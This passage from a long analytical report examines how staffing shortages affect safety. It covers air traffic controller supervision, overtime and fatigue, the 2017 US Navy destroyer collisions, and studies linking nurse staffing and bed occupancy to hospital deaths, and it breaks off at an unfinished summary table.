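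The clearest benefit of a dedicated supervisor was in rare runway configurations, which tower staff have less practice with. In the rarest ones, the median estimate of $k$ was 0.7 without a dedicated supervisor and 0.3 with one. The first figure means that a rare configuration roughly doubles the odds of an incursion ($e^{0.7} \approx 2.0$), and the second that it raises them by about 35%. The difference amounts to about a third lower risk:

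$$1 - e^{0.3 - 0.7} \approx 0.33$$

By the same formula, a dedicated supervisor would lower the risk by about 18% in a configuration used 2% of the time, but by only 2% in one used 20% of the time. Supervision otherwise made almost no difference to the baseline risk. In daytime with good visibility, the risk was slightly higher with a dedicated supervisor.

Departures produced a result that Öztürk could not explain. With a dedicated supervisor, the risk of an incursion rose slightly as departures increased. When the person in charge was also controlling traffic, it fell. He offered several possible explanations:

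- Supervisors may distract controllers, or controllers may be less vigilant because they expect a supervisor to catch their mistakes. A survey of 49 employees at a European air navigation provider linked high trust in supervisors with less safety-minded behaviour.
- Something the model leaves out may make certain busy departure periods risky and also make managers more likely to assign a dedicated supervisor.
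- With so few incursions, the pattern may be chance, though Öztürk thought it too strong to ignore.

The benefit in rare configurations comes from the same 317 incursions as the departure result, so if the departure result is due to chance or a flaw in the model, the benefit could be too. The paper's airport table adds up to about 350,000 hours, but the incursion model used 94,960, and the difference is unexplained.

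#### What adding supervisors would achieve

Öztürk used the model to estimate what would have happened if nine of the airports had added dedicated supervisors in the hours when they seemed most useful. These were hours among the riskiest quarter in which the model gave at least a 75% chance that a supervisor would lower the risk. At most airports, dedicated supervisors were less common in such hours than in general. Atlanta had one 43% of the time, compared with 60% overall. (Part of that gap may be built in, because the model can rate an hour as riskier when no dedicated supervisor was present.)

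In those hours, a dedicated supervisor lowered the estimated risk by 20% to 40%, depending on the airport, but there were few such hours. Adding 988 supervisor hours, a 3% increase, would have prevented about one of the nine airports' 87 incursions, with a 95% interval from 0.8 more incursions to 4.2 fewer. Öztürk considers this an upper bound on what supervisors could achieve, because he placed them where their estimated benefit was greatest.

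## Overtime, fatigue and shortages that feed themselves

Managers who are short of controllers can combine positions or ask people to work on their days off. Overtime rose from 2% of the hours US controllers worked in fiscal 2010 to 9% in fiscal 2024. The National Academies calculated that the average controller's annual overtime had increased by 126 hours, or 308%. Shepardson (2025), in *FAA air traffic overtime costs soar as hiring lags, report says*, put the new average at 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, and the FAA's overtime bill for 2024 at $200 million.

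Total working time rose much less, by about 47 hours a year per controller, because regular hours fell by about 79 over the same period. The share of regular hours that controllers spent handling traffic also fell, from 50% to 47%. The committee found this perplexing, since fewer people were handling more flights. FAA officials suggested that smoother traffic flow had made controllers more productive, but the committee could not test the idea.

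A few facilities are under severe strain that the averages don't show. The committee counted two-week time sheets with at least 96 hours, the equivalent of six eight-hour days each week. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2024, 6% of all time sheets reached that level, but at nine facilities more than 20% did. At those nine, 420 controllers worked that much in at least one pay period, and about a quarter of them did so in more than half of the pay periods. Most of them worked at New York's en route center.

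NATCA describes a much more widespread problem. According to The Public's Radio, the union says that over 41% of certified controllers work ten-hour days, six days a week. That schedule would come to 120 hours a fortnight, but few time sheets reached even 96. The two figures are compatible only if the union counted everyone who sometimes works such a week. The committee's count also misses some six-day weeks, because a six-day week followed by a five-day week adds up to only 88 hours.

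### From long weeks to lost sleep

A sixth working day removes a day of recovery. *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (2024), by the FAA's panel of three sleep scientists, examines the consequences. It uses the international aviation definition of fatigue, a state of reduced mental or physical performance caused by sleep loss, long hours awake, the body's daily rhythm or workload. The effects of these causes add up. The need for sleep grows with every hour awake, and lost sleep accumulates over a run of short nights. The body clock promotes sleep at night and wakefulness by day, so a controller on a night shift has to work against it and may then struggle to sleep the next morning. Long periods without a break, like the Washington supervisor's four hours, increase fatigue further.

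Lost sleep especially impairs attention, which controllers rely on to notice that two aircraft are converging. The risk remains on quiet shifts, because boredom can bring out tiredness that a busier shift would mask.

It is harder to say how much this matters in real work. In the English hospital, 12-hour nursing shifts had only weak effects on whether vital signs were checked late. For controllers, the National Academies committee could not separate the effects of understaffing from those of tiring schedules, or establish how either affects safety. It had asked for research on these questions in 2014, and the FAA began collecting data on fatigue and incidents, but outside researchers never got to analyse it.

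Hiring alone would not have cured the fatigue caused by the 2-2-1 rotation, because a fully staffed facility could run that schedule too. A controller might start at 1:30 p.m. on Monday and Tuesday and at 7 a.m. on Wednesday and Thursday, then return at 11 p.m. on Thursday for a night shift. Thursday's morning shift ended at 3 p.m., which left eight hours to travel home, sleep and travel back. Some controllers reported as little as three hours' sleep. The rotation also gave them more than 80 hours off before the next work week, which many liked. FAA and NASA surveys from the late 1990s and 2012 found this kind of rotation in use roughly 60% of the time.

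After the panel reported, the FAA (2024) ordered at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a night shift. NATCA, the controllers' union, objected that longer rests would leave gaps in the schedules of short-staffed facilities, and that fatigue would increase if managers filled those gaps with mandatory overtime (The Spokesman-Review, *Report cites red flags for fatigue risk among air traffic controllers*). The FAA and the union later agreed on 10 hours off between shifts, 12 hours off before and after a night shift, and a limit on consecutive overtime assignments.

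The new rest periods took effect in January 2025. A controller who finishes at 3 p.m. can no longer start again at 11 p.m., which rules out the tightest version of the 2-2-1. The FAA and NATCA also set up a working group on how to eliminate the rotation in 2026. Nobody yet knows how many more controllers the longer rests require, and the National Academies asked the FAA to work it out.

Rest rules also depend on enforcement. An FAA analysis found more than 4,000 violations of fatigue rules in published schedules for 2024. Some schedules had too little time between shifts, and others had more than six working days in a row. If 10,000 controllers each work about 208 shifts a year, that is roughly one violation per 500 shifts. But published schedules leave out changes that managers make later to cover sickness or bad weather. The scheduling software most facilities use checks very few of the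 rules. The committee could not tell whether the violations came from poor software, too few staff or both.

The FAA has had a programme for managing controllers' fatigue since 2011. In 2024 it had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff and at least 30 activities planned or in progress. The panel could not tell whether anyone had evaluated the programme's effectiveness. For example, programme staff could count the educational materials they had produced, but this did not show whether controllers had read them. The National Academies committee asked how an effective programme could have allowed the 2-2-1 schedule to continue, and suggested that a lack of money and staff might be limiting it. If so, the programme may also have had too few staff to check whether its work was helping.

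### Overtime without a shortage

The committee had hoped to use overtime to test the FAA's staffing standard. If the standard was sound, facilities that met it should have needed little overtime, and those below it should have needed a lot. FAA officials treated overtime above 2% of hours as a possible sign of too few staff.

Short-staffed facilities used more overtime. In 2024, it made up 9% to 12% of hours at facilities more than 15% below the staffing standard, depending on their size and complexity. At facilities more than 15% above the standard, it made up 6% to 7%, up from 1% or less in 2010. Among mid-sized facilities, those that just met the standard used as much overtime as those far below it, 11% of hours.

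Facilities with better staffing tended to use less overtime, but the overall correlation was weak. The committee reported it as −0.403 in its text and −0.358 in its table. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in overtime between facilities that staffing accounts for, about 13% to 16%. The correlation was stronger at the 21 en route centers, at −0.593, where staffing accounts for about 35% of the variation.

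The committee found very little correlation between overtime and staffing, whether it measured staffing against the FAA's standard or the union-backed one. NATCA could reply that the FAA's standard is too low, so a facility that meets it may still be short of people. That would explain why facilities at 100% of the standard need overtime, but not why facilities with more staff don't need much less of it.

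The committee also compared fiscal 2019 with fiscal 2024, grouping facilities by whether their traffic and their staffing had gone up or down:

| Change in traffic and staffing | Facilities | Traffic | Staffing relative to standard | Overtime per controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less traffic, better staffed | 71 | −14% | +16% | +82% |
| Less traffic, worse staffed | 59 | −9% | −12% | +109% |
| More traffic, better staffed | 51 | +15% | +11% | +106% |
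| More traffic, worse staffed | 82 | +15% | −13% | +138% |

Overtime rose most at facilities where traffic grew and staffing worsened, as one would expect if shortages cause overtime. But it also rose by 82% where traffic fell and staffing improved. The table exaggerates the rise at a typical facility because the committee left out the 50 facilities where overtime had not increased. For the same reason, the table can't show how often better staffing reduced overtime.

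The tower at Columbus, Ohio, is one of the 71 facilities in the top row. Between 2019 and 2024 its traffic fell by 8% and its number of certified controllers rose by 3%, yet overtime rose by 23%. An FAA case study attributed the increase to scheduling. The agency calculated that the tower needed 139 controller shifts a week, but managers had scheduled 187, or 35% more. On Mondays they scheduled 27 people, compared with 18 in the FAA's version. Staff complained of mandatory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on their overtime days. The average time each controller spent handling traffic per shift fell from 4 hours 37 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes.

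Local managers and union officials negotiate how many people each shift should have, and they do not have to choose the most efficient number. At Columbus, managers also exceeded the agreed number on peak days and granted more leave than the local agreement required. The FAA bought software in 2010 that could produce better schedules, and two en route centers tested it successfully, but in 2017 the agency gave up on introducing it everywhere. Union representatives said it had many bugs and was incompatible with their labour contract.

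It is unclear how widely the Columbus explanation applies. The FAA wrote the case study, and it has an interest in showing that it needs better schedules rather than more people. An efficient schedule may also leave little slack for sickness. The committee had no shift data for other facilities, so it could say only that poor scheduling was a plausible cause elsewhere. Still, high overtime alone does not prove that a facility is short of staff, and hiring more people won't necessarily reduce it, though a controller who works an extra shift loses a day of rest whatever the reason for it.

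### How a shortage can grow

Understaffing leads to overtime, which leads to fatigue. This becomes a loop if tired people leave, because those who remain then have to work even more overtime.

Suppose a facility needs 100 controllers, and in a normal year six leave and six trainees qualify. A hiring freeze then cuts the staff to 90. If people keep leaving at the normal rate of 6%, 5.4 leave the next year while six qualify, and the facility slowly recovers. But the remaining 90 each have 11% more work, which they cover with overtime. If the overtime pushes the departure rate up to 8%, 7.2 people leave and the shortage grows. The shortage grows at any departure rate above 6.7%, so even a small increase from overtime can stop the recovery.

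Training can create a similar loop, since it takes up certified controllers' time. The FAA's expert panel listed going without training as one of the ways short-staffed facilities cope. If only five trainees qualify in a year instead of six, the imaginary facility shrinks even when people leave at the normal rate. Managers can break both loops by bringing in more recruits, but only if someone has time to train them.

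For controllers, neither loop has been measured in full. The National Academies documented the rise in overtime but did not examine whether controllers who worked more of it were more likely to leave. Its overtime figures also don't include how many training hours facilities gave up, or how much later trainees qualified as a result.

### When the lower standard becomes the standard

A shortage can also persist because people stop noticing it. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, studied how this might happen at a large UK bank's consumer lending centre. They modelled mathematically how the centre handled work, hired staff, used overtime and set its expectations of quality, and fitted the model to the bank's records, interviews and their own observations. In the model, a temporary rise in demand could permanently lower the standard of service and cost the bank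 revenue.

In the earlier example, after two of the ten case reviewers left, the other eight could keep up by spending eight minutes on each case instead of ten. If managers then adopt eight minutes as the standard time, the staffing formula will show that eight reviewers are enough. The records will no longer show any vacancies or any reason to hire, even if reviewers used to spend the missing two minutes double-checking their conclusions.

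Something similar could happen with air traffic control staffing standards. Flights per controller have risen by about 20% since 2010, but traffic counts and time sheets can't show whether controllers have become more productive or are skipping work, such as a second look at a quiet corner of the screen. The National Academies committee noted that if controllers really have become more productive, the FAA should update the task times in its staffing model. If they are skipping work, the update would make those omissions part of the standard.

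Oliva and Sterman estimated parts of their model from real data, but the lasting decline is a result of the model as a whole. They studied a single bank office, where poor work cost money but did not endanger lives.

### Why prevention loses to urgent work

Overstretched staff may also neglect the work that would make their jobs easier. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. When output falls short of a target, people can work harder, or they can improve the process by maintaining machines, training staff and removing the causes of defects. Improving the process has longer-lasting benefits, but it takes time away from today's output.

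If a supervisor skips a machine's scheduled maintenance, the machine runs for longer that week and output rises. Repenning and Sterman call this the grace period, and it makes the decision look sensible. Later the machine breaks down more often, output falls, and the supervisor has even less time for maintenance. The loop can also work in a company's favour, because maintenance that reduces breakdowns leaves staff more time for maintenance.

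Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, examined two programmes in one division of a US carmaker, based mainly on 64 interviews. They identified four reasons why prevention tends to lose:

- **Visibility.** Defective parts pile up on the factory floor, while their cause may be hidden inside a machine.
- **Delay.** Extra effort raises output today, but prevention may take months or years to pay off.
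- **Uncertainty.** A supervisor knows roughly what an hour of overtime will produce. An hour spent looking for the cause of a fault may produce nothing.
- **Sunk costs.** A half-finished or defective product represents money already spent, so people want to rescue it. Preventing future defects does nothing for it.

Safety checks share most of these disadvantages, since a successful check often leaves nothing to see.

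One of the carmaker's programmes asked engineers to document new technologies so that colleagues could reuse them. Engineers told the interviewers they supported the idea but had no time for it, because launching products on time came first. Their managers blamed a lack of discipline. A manager who believes this will add controls and reporting, which leaves engineers with even less time. The director of the Bureau of Prisons gave a similar explanation for the failures in the Manhattan jail. Managers who explain a problem this way are sometimes right, but they have little reason to look for a shortage.

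The carmaker avoided the trap in its other programme. Under the same executive, that programme cut the average time to manufacture a product from about 15 days to less than one.

Repenning and Sterman measured that improvement, but they inferred the loop as a whole from interviews, most of them about past events. Their simulations show that the loop could produce the decline people described, but not how often it does. The companies were also under pressure to produce more, which isn't quite the same as being short of staff. Tucker and Edmondson's study of hospital nurses offers some support, since the nurses rarely dealt with the causes of problems that kept taking up their time.

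### The US Navy before and after 2017

Many of these elements occurred together in the US Navy. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship off Japan, and in August the USS John S. McCain collided with another near Singapore. The collisions killed 17 sailors. The Navy found that overwork, fatigue and poor training had contributed to them.

Both ships belonged to a fleet that had for years done more work with fewer resources. According to *Navy Readiness* (2017), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Navy had reduced its crews in the early 2000s without analysis to support the cuts. It set crew sizes using an assumed workweek that did not match the hours sailors worked, and some worked more than 100 hours a week. To meet demand, the Navy lengthened deployments, shortened training periods and put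 off maintenance.

Destroyers and cruisers based in Japan had no dedicated training periods in their schedules. Crews must periodically renew certifications in skills such as seamanship, and CNN (2017) reported that the share of expired certifications on these ships had risen from 7% in January 2015 to 37% in June 2017. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier. Defense Daily reported that eight of the 11 ships had an expired seamanship certification. Lapsed certifications no longer kept these ships in port.

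The certifications are weaker evidence about the collisions themselves. In a later GAO count, which Gant News published, 15 of the Fitzgerald's 22 certifications had expired but only seven of the McCain's, or 32%, slightly below the average for ships based in Japan. The McCain's two longest-expired certifications covered cruise missiles and surface fire support, which have little to do with avoiding a merchant ship. Most ships with expired seamanship certifications did not have a fatal collision that year. The Navy also objected to GAO's findings, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017).

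Maintenance looks most like the loop that Repenning and Sterman described. Between fiscal 2011 and 2016, maintenance overran on 107 of 169 surface ships, taking up 6,603 days when they could have trained or operated. If other ships had to cover those days, they would have had less time for their own maintenance and training. GAO measured the overruns and the decline in the ships' condition, but not how much each contributed to the other.

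The shortage got worse after the collisions. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) reported that ships were on average 8% short of the enlisted sailors they required in October 2016 and 15% short in September 2020. The Navy's internal reports understated the gap because they measured crews against a lower standard, the number of positions the Navy had funded, rather than the number its workload studies called for. Suppose a ship requires 100 sailors, has funding for 90 and sails with 85. It is 15% short of what it needs but less than 6% short of its funded positions.

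Sleep also remained short. From a 2020 survey, GAO estimated that 67% of officers had slept five hours or less a day on their latest deployment, and only 14% had slept the recommended seven or more. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reported an average of 5.25 hours across the surface fleet. The Navy's standard was at least 7.5 hours available for sleep, though people rarely sleep for all of that time.

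The Navy began tracking crews against required positions in 2021, but GAO found that the Navy's measure of skill and experience counted some junior sailors as filling senior positions, according to gCaptain.

By September 2023 the Navy had carried out four of the eight recommendations that GAO made in 2021, and by January 2026 it had carried out no more. It now requires ships to collect fatigue data and sets crew targets based on risk. It has not fixed the causes of the fatigue, and two pilot programmes that monitor sailors' sleep lack dedicated funding to expand. In a 2022 survey, the leading causes of poor sleep were workload and uncomfortable mattresses. The Navy expects to have a plan for funding and introducing a fatigue management system by September 2027 and to finish developing new mattresses a year later. GAO says the Navy must also deal with its shortage of sailors.

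## What shortages do to near misses and deaths

If short staffing reduces the margin for error, near misses and deaths should become more common as shortages get worse. Public figures for US aviation don't show that pattern. Hospital researchers, who have far more deaths to study, find that patients are more likely to die when registered nurses are scarce, though they disagree about how large the effect is and at what staffing level it begins.

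### The US aviation record

Overtime per US controller roughly quadrupled between fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2024. Serious runway incursions (Categories A and B) rose and fell over the same period without a lasting trend. The FAA recorded 67 in fiscal 2000 and six in fiscal 2010, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2017). The number rose to 19 in fiscal 2016, fell to eight a year later (Flight Safety Foundation, 2018), and was back up to 18 by 2022 (Flying's *Serious U.S. Airport Runway Incursions are Declining, FAA Says*).

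The National Academies found that the rate of serious runway incursions in 2022 and 2023 was similar to rates before the pandemic. The rate then fell from 0.400 per million takeoffs and landings in 2023 to 0.124 in 2024, according to FAA figures published by NBAA (2025), a business aviation association. Serious incursions rose by 44% in 2025, reversing part of that improvement. Ryan, in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, calculates that this would mean 13, up from nine in fiscal 2024. (Broderick, in *U.S. Runway Safety Improved In 2024, FAA Data Shows*, gives seven for 2024, perhaps because that count covers the calendar year.) Incursions of all severities totaled just over 1,600 in 2025, about 1% fewer than the year before.

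In the air, the comparable event is a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The FAA's en route centers reported an average of 10.33 per million operations from fiscal 2017 through 2019. The rate was 8.2 in fiscal 2022 and 8.59 in fiscal 2023, the last year in the National Academies series.

Fatal accidents are rarer still. An earlier National Academies committee found that air traffic control contributed to 66 of them from 1990 to 2012, or 0.8% of all fatal crashes, and only three involved airlines. Between 2012 and 2024, investigators did not directly implicate controllers in any fatal accident involving a commercial flight. The Washington and LaGuardia collisions then happened within 14 months of each other, but investigators have not attributed either to a shortage of controllers.

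### Why the counts reveal so little

Serious incursions are too rare to reveal a moderate change in risk. If 2024 and 2025 were equally risky and equally busy, chance alone would split 22 incursions at least as unevenly as nine and 13 about half the time. The 44% increase is therefore very weak evidence that runways became more dangerous.

The two rates work out to about 22 serious incursions in 2023 and seven in 2024, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance. But controllers take years to train, so better staffing can't explain a fall of two-thirds in one year.

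Another weakness of comparing recent years with those before the pandemic is that the FAA was already short of controllers in 2017 to 2019. Similar rates before and after the pandemic may mean only that two short-staffed periods were about equally risky.

Controllers' errors also cause only a minority of incursions. In 2023, pilots' mistakes accounted for 60% of incursions, vehicles and pedestrians for 20%, and controllers' errors, categorized as operational incidents, for the other 20% (FAA's *Ending Serious Close Calls*). If a shortage made controllers' errors 25% more frequent, the total number of incursions would rise by only 5%.

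A shortage could still make pilots' mistakes more dangerous, because an attentive controller can catch some of them. At New York's JFK airport in January 2023, a crew crossed a runway after the controller had told them to hold. The controller didn't notice, and their plane nearly collided with another aircraft.

Other safety work can also hide an effect of staffing. Wilder (2026) reports that annual incursions fell by 77% at places where airports had redesigned confusing taxiways. The FAA had singled out these places because they had unusually many incursions, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

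Over longer periods, the totals depend on what counts as an incursion. FAA's *Runway Safety Report 1997–2000* gives 431 incursions in 2000, while Good Morning America (2023) cites FAA figures of 987 for 2002 and 1,633 for 2022. Incursions are unlikely to have more than doubled in two years, so the later series probably uses a broader definition.

The number of recorded events also depends on how consistently staff report them. The FAA's *Runway Safety Report 2013–2014* linked an increase in recorded incursions to a better reporting culture. A shortage could instead reduce reporting. Controllers must make sure that any unsafe event they are involved in or see is reported, and they can also file voluntary reports. Suppose a facility has 100 minor events a year and its staff report 80 of them. If a shortage raises the number of events to 120 but the busier staff report only 65% of them, the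 facility's records would show a slight improvement, from 80 events to 78.

Controllers may file fewer reports when they are short-staffed, but this is a guess, and there is no direct evidence for it here. The nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson observed did report few of the problems they ran into.

Canadian figures are equally hard to interpret. Incursions there reached a record 639 in 2024, while high-risk ones have stayed at about one a year since 2018. The head of Canada's Transportation Safety Board blames the rising total on a shortage of controllers, as well as heavier traffic and more complicated ground operations (The Canadian Press, 2026). We can't tell from the totals how much each of these causes, or better reporting, contributed to the rise.

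Researchers have too few serious incursions to analyse, and their counts of the more common minor ones depend more on people's willingness to report them. The FAA has an automated system that avoids this problem by searching radar data for risky situations, including some that broke no rule, but its results are confidential. The National Academies committee, working from public totals, said it could not tell whether controllers' actions had changed the risk of an accident. Öztürk's study of 40 airports used hourly data and found no clear relationship between workload and incursions.

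### Registered nurses and deaths on English wards

Hospitals avoid both problems. Thousands of patients die in them, and a death goes on record however busy the staff are.

*Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018) covers 138,133 patients on 32 wards of one English hospital, the same wards and years in which Redfern and colleagues measured late vital signs checks. The researchers used rosters and payment records to find how many hours registered nurses and assistants worked each day. They compared each day's staffing with that ward's own average, which was close to its planned level, and added up what each patient experienced over the first five days of their stay. They adjusted for each patient's diagnosis, age, other illnesses and first set of vital signs.

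Of the patients, 4.1% died in hospital. Each day with fewer registered nurse hours than the ward's average was associated with a 3% higher hazard of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 6%). The hazard is the rate at which patients still in hospital die. For a patient with a 4% risk of dying, two such days would mean a risk of about 4.2%, or roughly two extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

An extra registered nurse hour per patient per day was associated with a 3% lower hazard for each day it continued, though the confidence interval reached zero. On a 24-bed ward, that is about one more nurse on every shift. Griffiths and colleagues looked for a point at which a shortage suddenly became more dangerous and found none. The hazard changed steadily across the full range of registered nurse staffing.

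Patients, however, had a higher hazard of death when assistant hours were either below or above average. Extra assistants might reduce registered nurses' direct contact with patients, or managers might call in assistants when patients are sicker, although the hospital's risk measures showed no evidence of that.

Comparing a ward with itself rules out some alternative explanations, such as better-funded hospitals having both more nurses and better equipment. But it can't measure the effect of a chronic shortage, because the shortage becomes the ward's average. The workload measures used by Kc and Terwiesch and by Öztürk have the same limitation. The study covers only one hospital, and an unmeasured factor could still affect both staffing and deaths on the same day.

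*Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design but measured staffing by the fill rate. It examined 53 wards in three hospitals run by one NHS trust during 2017. At least one patient died on 1,198 of the 19,287 ward-days.

The fill rate for registered nurses had a barely significant relationship with deaths (p = 0.04), while the fill rate for all nursing staff had no statistically significant relationship. One extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with 9.6% lower odds of a death on the ward that day, with a confidence interval from 18% lower to almost no difference. Hours worked by assistants and by agency nurses were not significantly associated with deaths, and senior nurses seemed to matter more than junior ones.

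Zaranko and colleagues also tested whether larger shortfalls were worse:

| Registered nurse hours below plan | Odds of a death that day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 4% higher | 7% lower to 17% higher |
| 8 or more | 6% higher | 6% lower to 20% higher |
| 12 or more | 9% higher | 5% lower to 26% higher |
| 16 or more | 23% higher | 0.3% to 50% higher |
| 20 or more | 26% higher | 2% lower to 62% higher |
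| 24 or more | 37% higher | 1% to 85% higher |

They think the jump at 16 hours may mark a threshold that a ward crosses when it is missing more than one nurse. The evidence is weak. The intervals overlap almost completely, and the result for 20 hours isn't significant even though the one for 16 is. The groups also overlap, since a day that is 24 hours short appears in every row. To locate a threshold, they would have needed to compare days four to eight hours short with days eight to 12 hours short, and so on.

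The study could also have understated the effect. If managers try harder to fill shifts when patients are very ill, well-staffed days will include more patients who were likely to die anyway. And on an average day staff worked 96% of planned registered nurse hours, so the data provide little evidence about severe shortages.

### A threshold at 92.5% occupancy

The best-known evidence for a threshold concerns hospital bed occupancy. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013; published in a journal in 2015) analysed 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals, all with one of six dangerous conditions, such as a heart attack, stroke or pneumonia. For each of a patient's first seven days, the researchers used the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far to estimate the chance of dying.

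They allowed the effect of occupancy to change at some level $\tau$, which they estimated from the data. In their model, occupancy $X$ contributes this amount to a patient's risk score for the day:

$$\beta_1 X + \beta_2 \max\{X - \tau,\ 0\}$$

The second term is zero below $\tau$, so the slope of the risk score is $\beta_1$ below $\tau$ and $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ above it. The best estimate of $\tau$ was 92.5% (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%). Below that level, the slope was 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero. Above it, the slope was 1.77. This model fitted the data significantly better than a single straight line.

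About 17% of the patients experienced occupancy above 92.5%, and 541 of them died. According to the model, 78 of those deaths, or one in seven, would not have happened if occupancy had never exceeded the threshold. Those 78 were one in 55 of all deaths in the sample.

The 92.5% threshold is a share of the largest number of patients a department had at midnight on any day observed, not of the hospital's official number of beds. Kuntz and colleagues used this peak as the department's capacity because they didn't know how many beds were in use. A department whose busiest night had 40 patients would cross the threshold at 37. The researchers also lacked daily staffing figures. A fuller department has more patients per nurse if staffing stays the same, but managers may have called in extra nurses, or more nurses may have been off sick.

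Busy doctors also tend to send healthier patients home early, which leaves a sicker group behind and can make a full ward look more dangerous than it is. Kuntz and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways and found nearly the same threshold each time.

### How a threshold can arise

Kuntz and colleagues explain the threshold by the order in which a hospital uses up its buffers. A hospital normally has some empty beds, because planners usually aim for average occupancy of 85% to 90%. As those fill, managers can ask for overtime, bring in temporary staff or cancel planned operations. Doctors and nurses can work harder and give priority to the sickest patients. Once these options run out, staff have to cut corners even with the sickest patients, and stress makes mistakes more likely.

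Suppose a ward's regular nurses can properly look after 24 patients. Overtime raises that to 27, and postponing less urgent care raises it to 29. A 30th patient would take time away from someone seriously ill. Deaths would stay level as the workload grew to 29 patients and start to rise only after that.

A chronic shortage could lower that threshold. If the ward has lost some nurses and needs the same overtime to look after 24 patients, it may run out of options at 26. This follows from the explanation, but Kuntz and colleagues couldn't test it because they had no staffing data.

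The explanation might also reconcile their result with the steady effect that Griffiths and colleagues found. If some wards run out of buffers after losing a few nurse hours and others only after losing many, the average across wards will look like a gradual slope. But a gradual slope would also appear if there were no thresholds.

If the risk of death rises in a straight line with occupancy, moving patients from a full hospital to an emptier one lowers the risk in the first and raises it equally in the second. If there is a threshold, the move saves lives as long as the second hospital stays below it. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that nearby hospitals could have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths by sharing capacity, though they left out the costs and difficulties of transferring patients.

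### The Swiss thresholds

A hospital's occupancy threshold is the level above which the risk of death increases, according to Niggli's announcement for the University of Basel, *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*. These thresholds seem to vary widely. In the university's study, *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, Sharma, Moffa and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,152,506 cases at 102 Swiss hospitals and report thresholds from 42.1% occupancy at one small hospital to 95.9% at a university hospital.

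Sharma and colleagues set each hospital's threshold at the 85th percentile of its own daily occupancy, rather than estimating it from the hospital's deaths, so roughly the busiest 15% of days counted as high. They measured each day's occupancy as a percentage of the hospital's busiest day of the year. A small hospital with one exceptionally busy day and many quiet ones will therefore have a low threshold, whether or not patients are in danger at that level. The range from 42.1% to 95.9% reflects differences in occupancy patterns and doesn't show where hospitals become unsafe.

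The study found a small increase in deaths after unusually busy days. Each extra day of high occupancy was associated with 2% higher odds of dying within 14 days (95% confidence interval 1% to 3%). Since 1.5% of patients died in that time, this is about three extra deaths per 10,000 patients.

Sharma and colleagues call the effect causal because their method accounts for a feedback that ordinary regression handles badly. How full a hospital is today affects how many patients staff admit and discharge tomorrow, which changes tomorrow's occupancy. The method works only if the researchers have measured everything important that affects both occupancy and deaths, but they had no data on staffing.

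### When nurses leave for unrelated reasons

All these studies share a weakness, because whatever makes a ward short-staffed or full on a given day might also make its patients more likely to die. Researchers can avoid this problem when nurses leave for reasons unrelated to patients.

In 1994, the Danish government offered parents up to a year's leave for each child aged eight or under. More than 97% of Danish nurses were women, and many took the leave. Few doctors did. Employers replaced the nursing assistants who were away but couldn't replace the nurses. Friedrich and Hackmann (2021) estimate in *The Returns to Nursing* that the programme reduced the number of working nurses by 15% in hospitals and 10% in nursing homes.

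Counties lost different shares of their nurses, depending partly on how many had young children. Friedrich and Hackmann compared changes in patients' outcomes between counties that lost more nurses and counties that lost fewer. In hospitals, many more heart attack patients were readmitted within 30 days, but the researchers found no evidence of more deaths. In nursing homes, deaths rose substantially.

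In an earlier version of the paper, Friedrich and Hackmann (2017) put the increase at 13% among residents aged 85 and over during the first three years. They calculated that the programme removed 1,200 nurses and led to about 1,700 more deaths a year. The exact number deserves caution because more than one extra death a year for each nurse removed is a very large effect, and the estimate comes from comparing only 16 county-level areas.

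They suggest that hospitals coped better than nursing homes because hospital doctors treat the most serious cases. Hospitals had 3.3 nurses for every doctor, while nursing homes had about 300. Hospitals also put off introducing new technology, sent some less urgent patients elsewhere and staggered their nurses' leave. In a nursing home, a nurse is usually the person who notices that a resident needs hospital treatment. After the nurses left, fewer of the sickest residents went to hospital, and more died of heart, circulatory and lung conditions that a hospital might have treated.

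Of these studies, this one comes closest to a chronic shortage, because the nurses were missing for years. It also shows that an organisation's average result can mislead, because losing nurses did little detectable harm where someone else could catch a deteriorating patient, and far more where the nurse was the main safeguard.

After the Swiss franc rose in 2011, nurses at German hospitals near the border left for better-paid jobs in Switzerland. *The Deadly Consequences of Labor Scarcity* (Schlenker, 2024) compared these hospitals with similar ones elsewhere and found that the border hospitals lost 12.5% of their nurse staffing. Staff provided less intensive care and concentrated on urgent cases, but deaths in hospital still rose by 4.4%, mainly among older and emergency patients.

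It is unclear why deaths rose in German hospitals and not in Danish ones. The Danish hospitals may have had more slack, or the data may have been too imprecise to show a small increase. A 4.4% rise means about 104 deaths instead of 100, which is easy to miss. Friedrich and Hackmann also cite a study of nurses' strikes in New York State that found a large rise in deaths among heart attack patients, though a strike is sudden and leaves little time to adapt.

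Patient safety can depend as much on which staff leave as on how many, and a simple head count would not show this. After the 2016 Brexit vote, fewer nurses from the European Union came to work in England, and hospitals hired more from other countries. Deaths and unplanned readmissions rose at the hospitals that had relied most on EU nurses. Healthcare in Europe reports that the researchers thought the most likely reason was that the new recruits had less experience or skill.

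### How firm each finding is

The evidence is strongest where nurses left for reasons unrelated to their patients, and weakest in aviation:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
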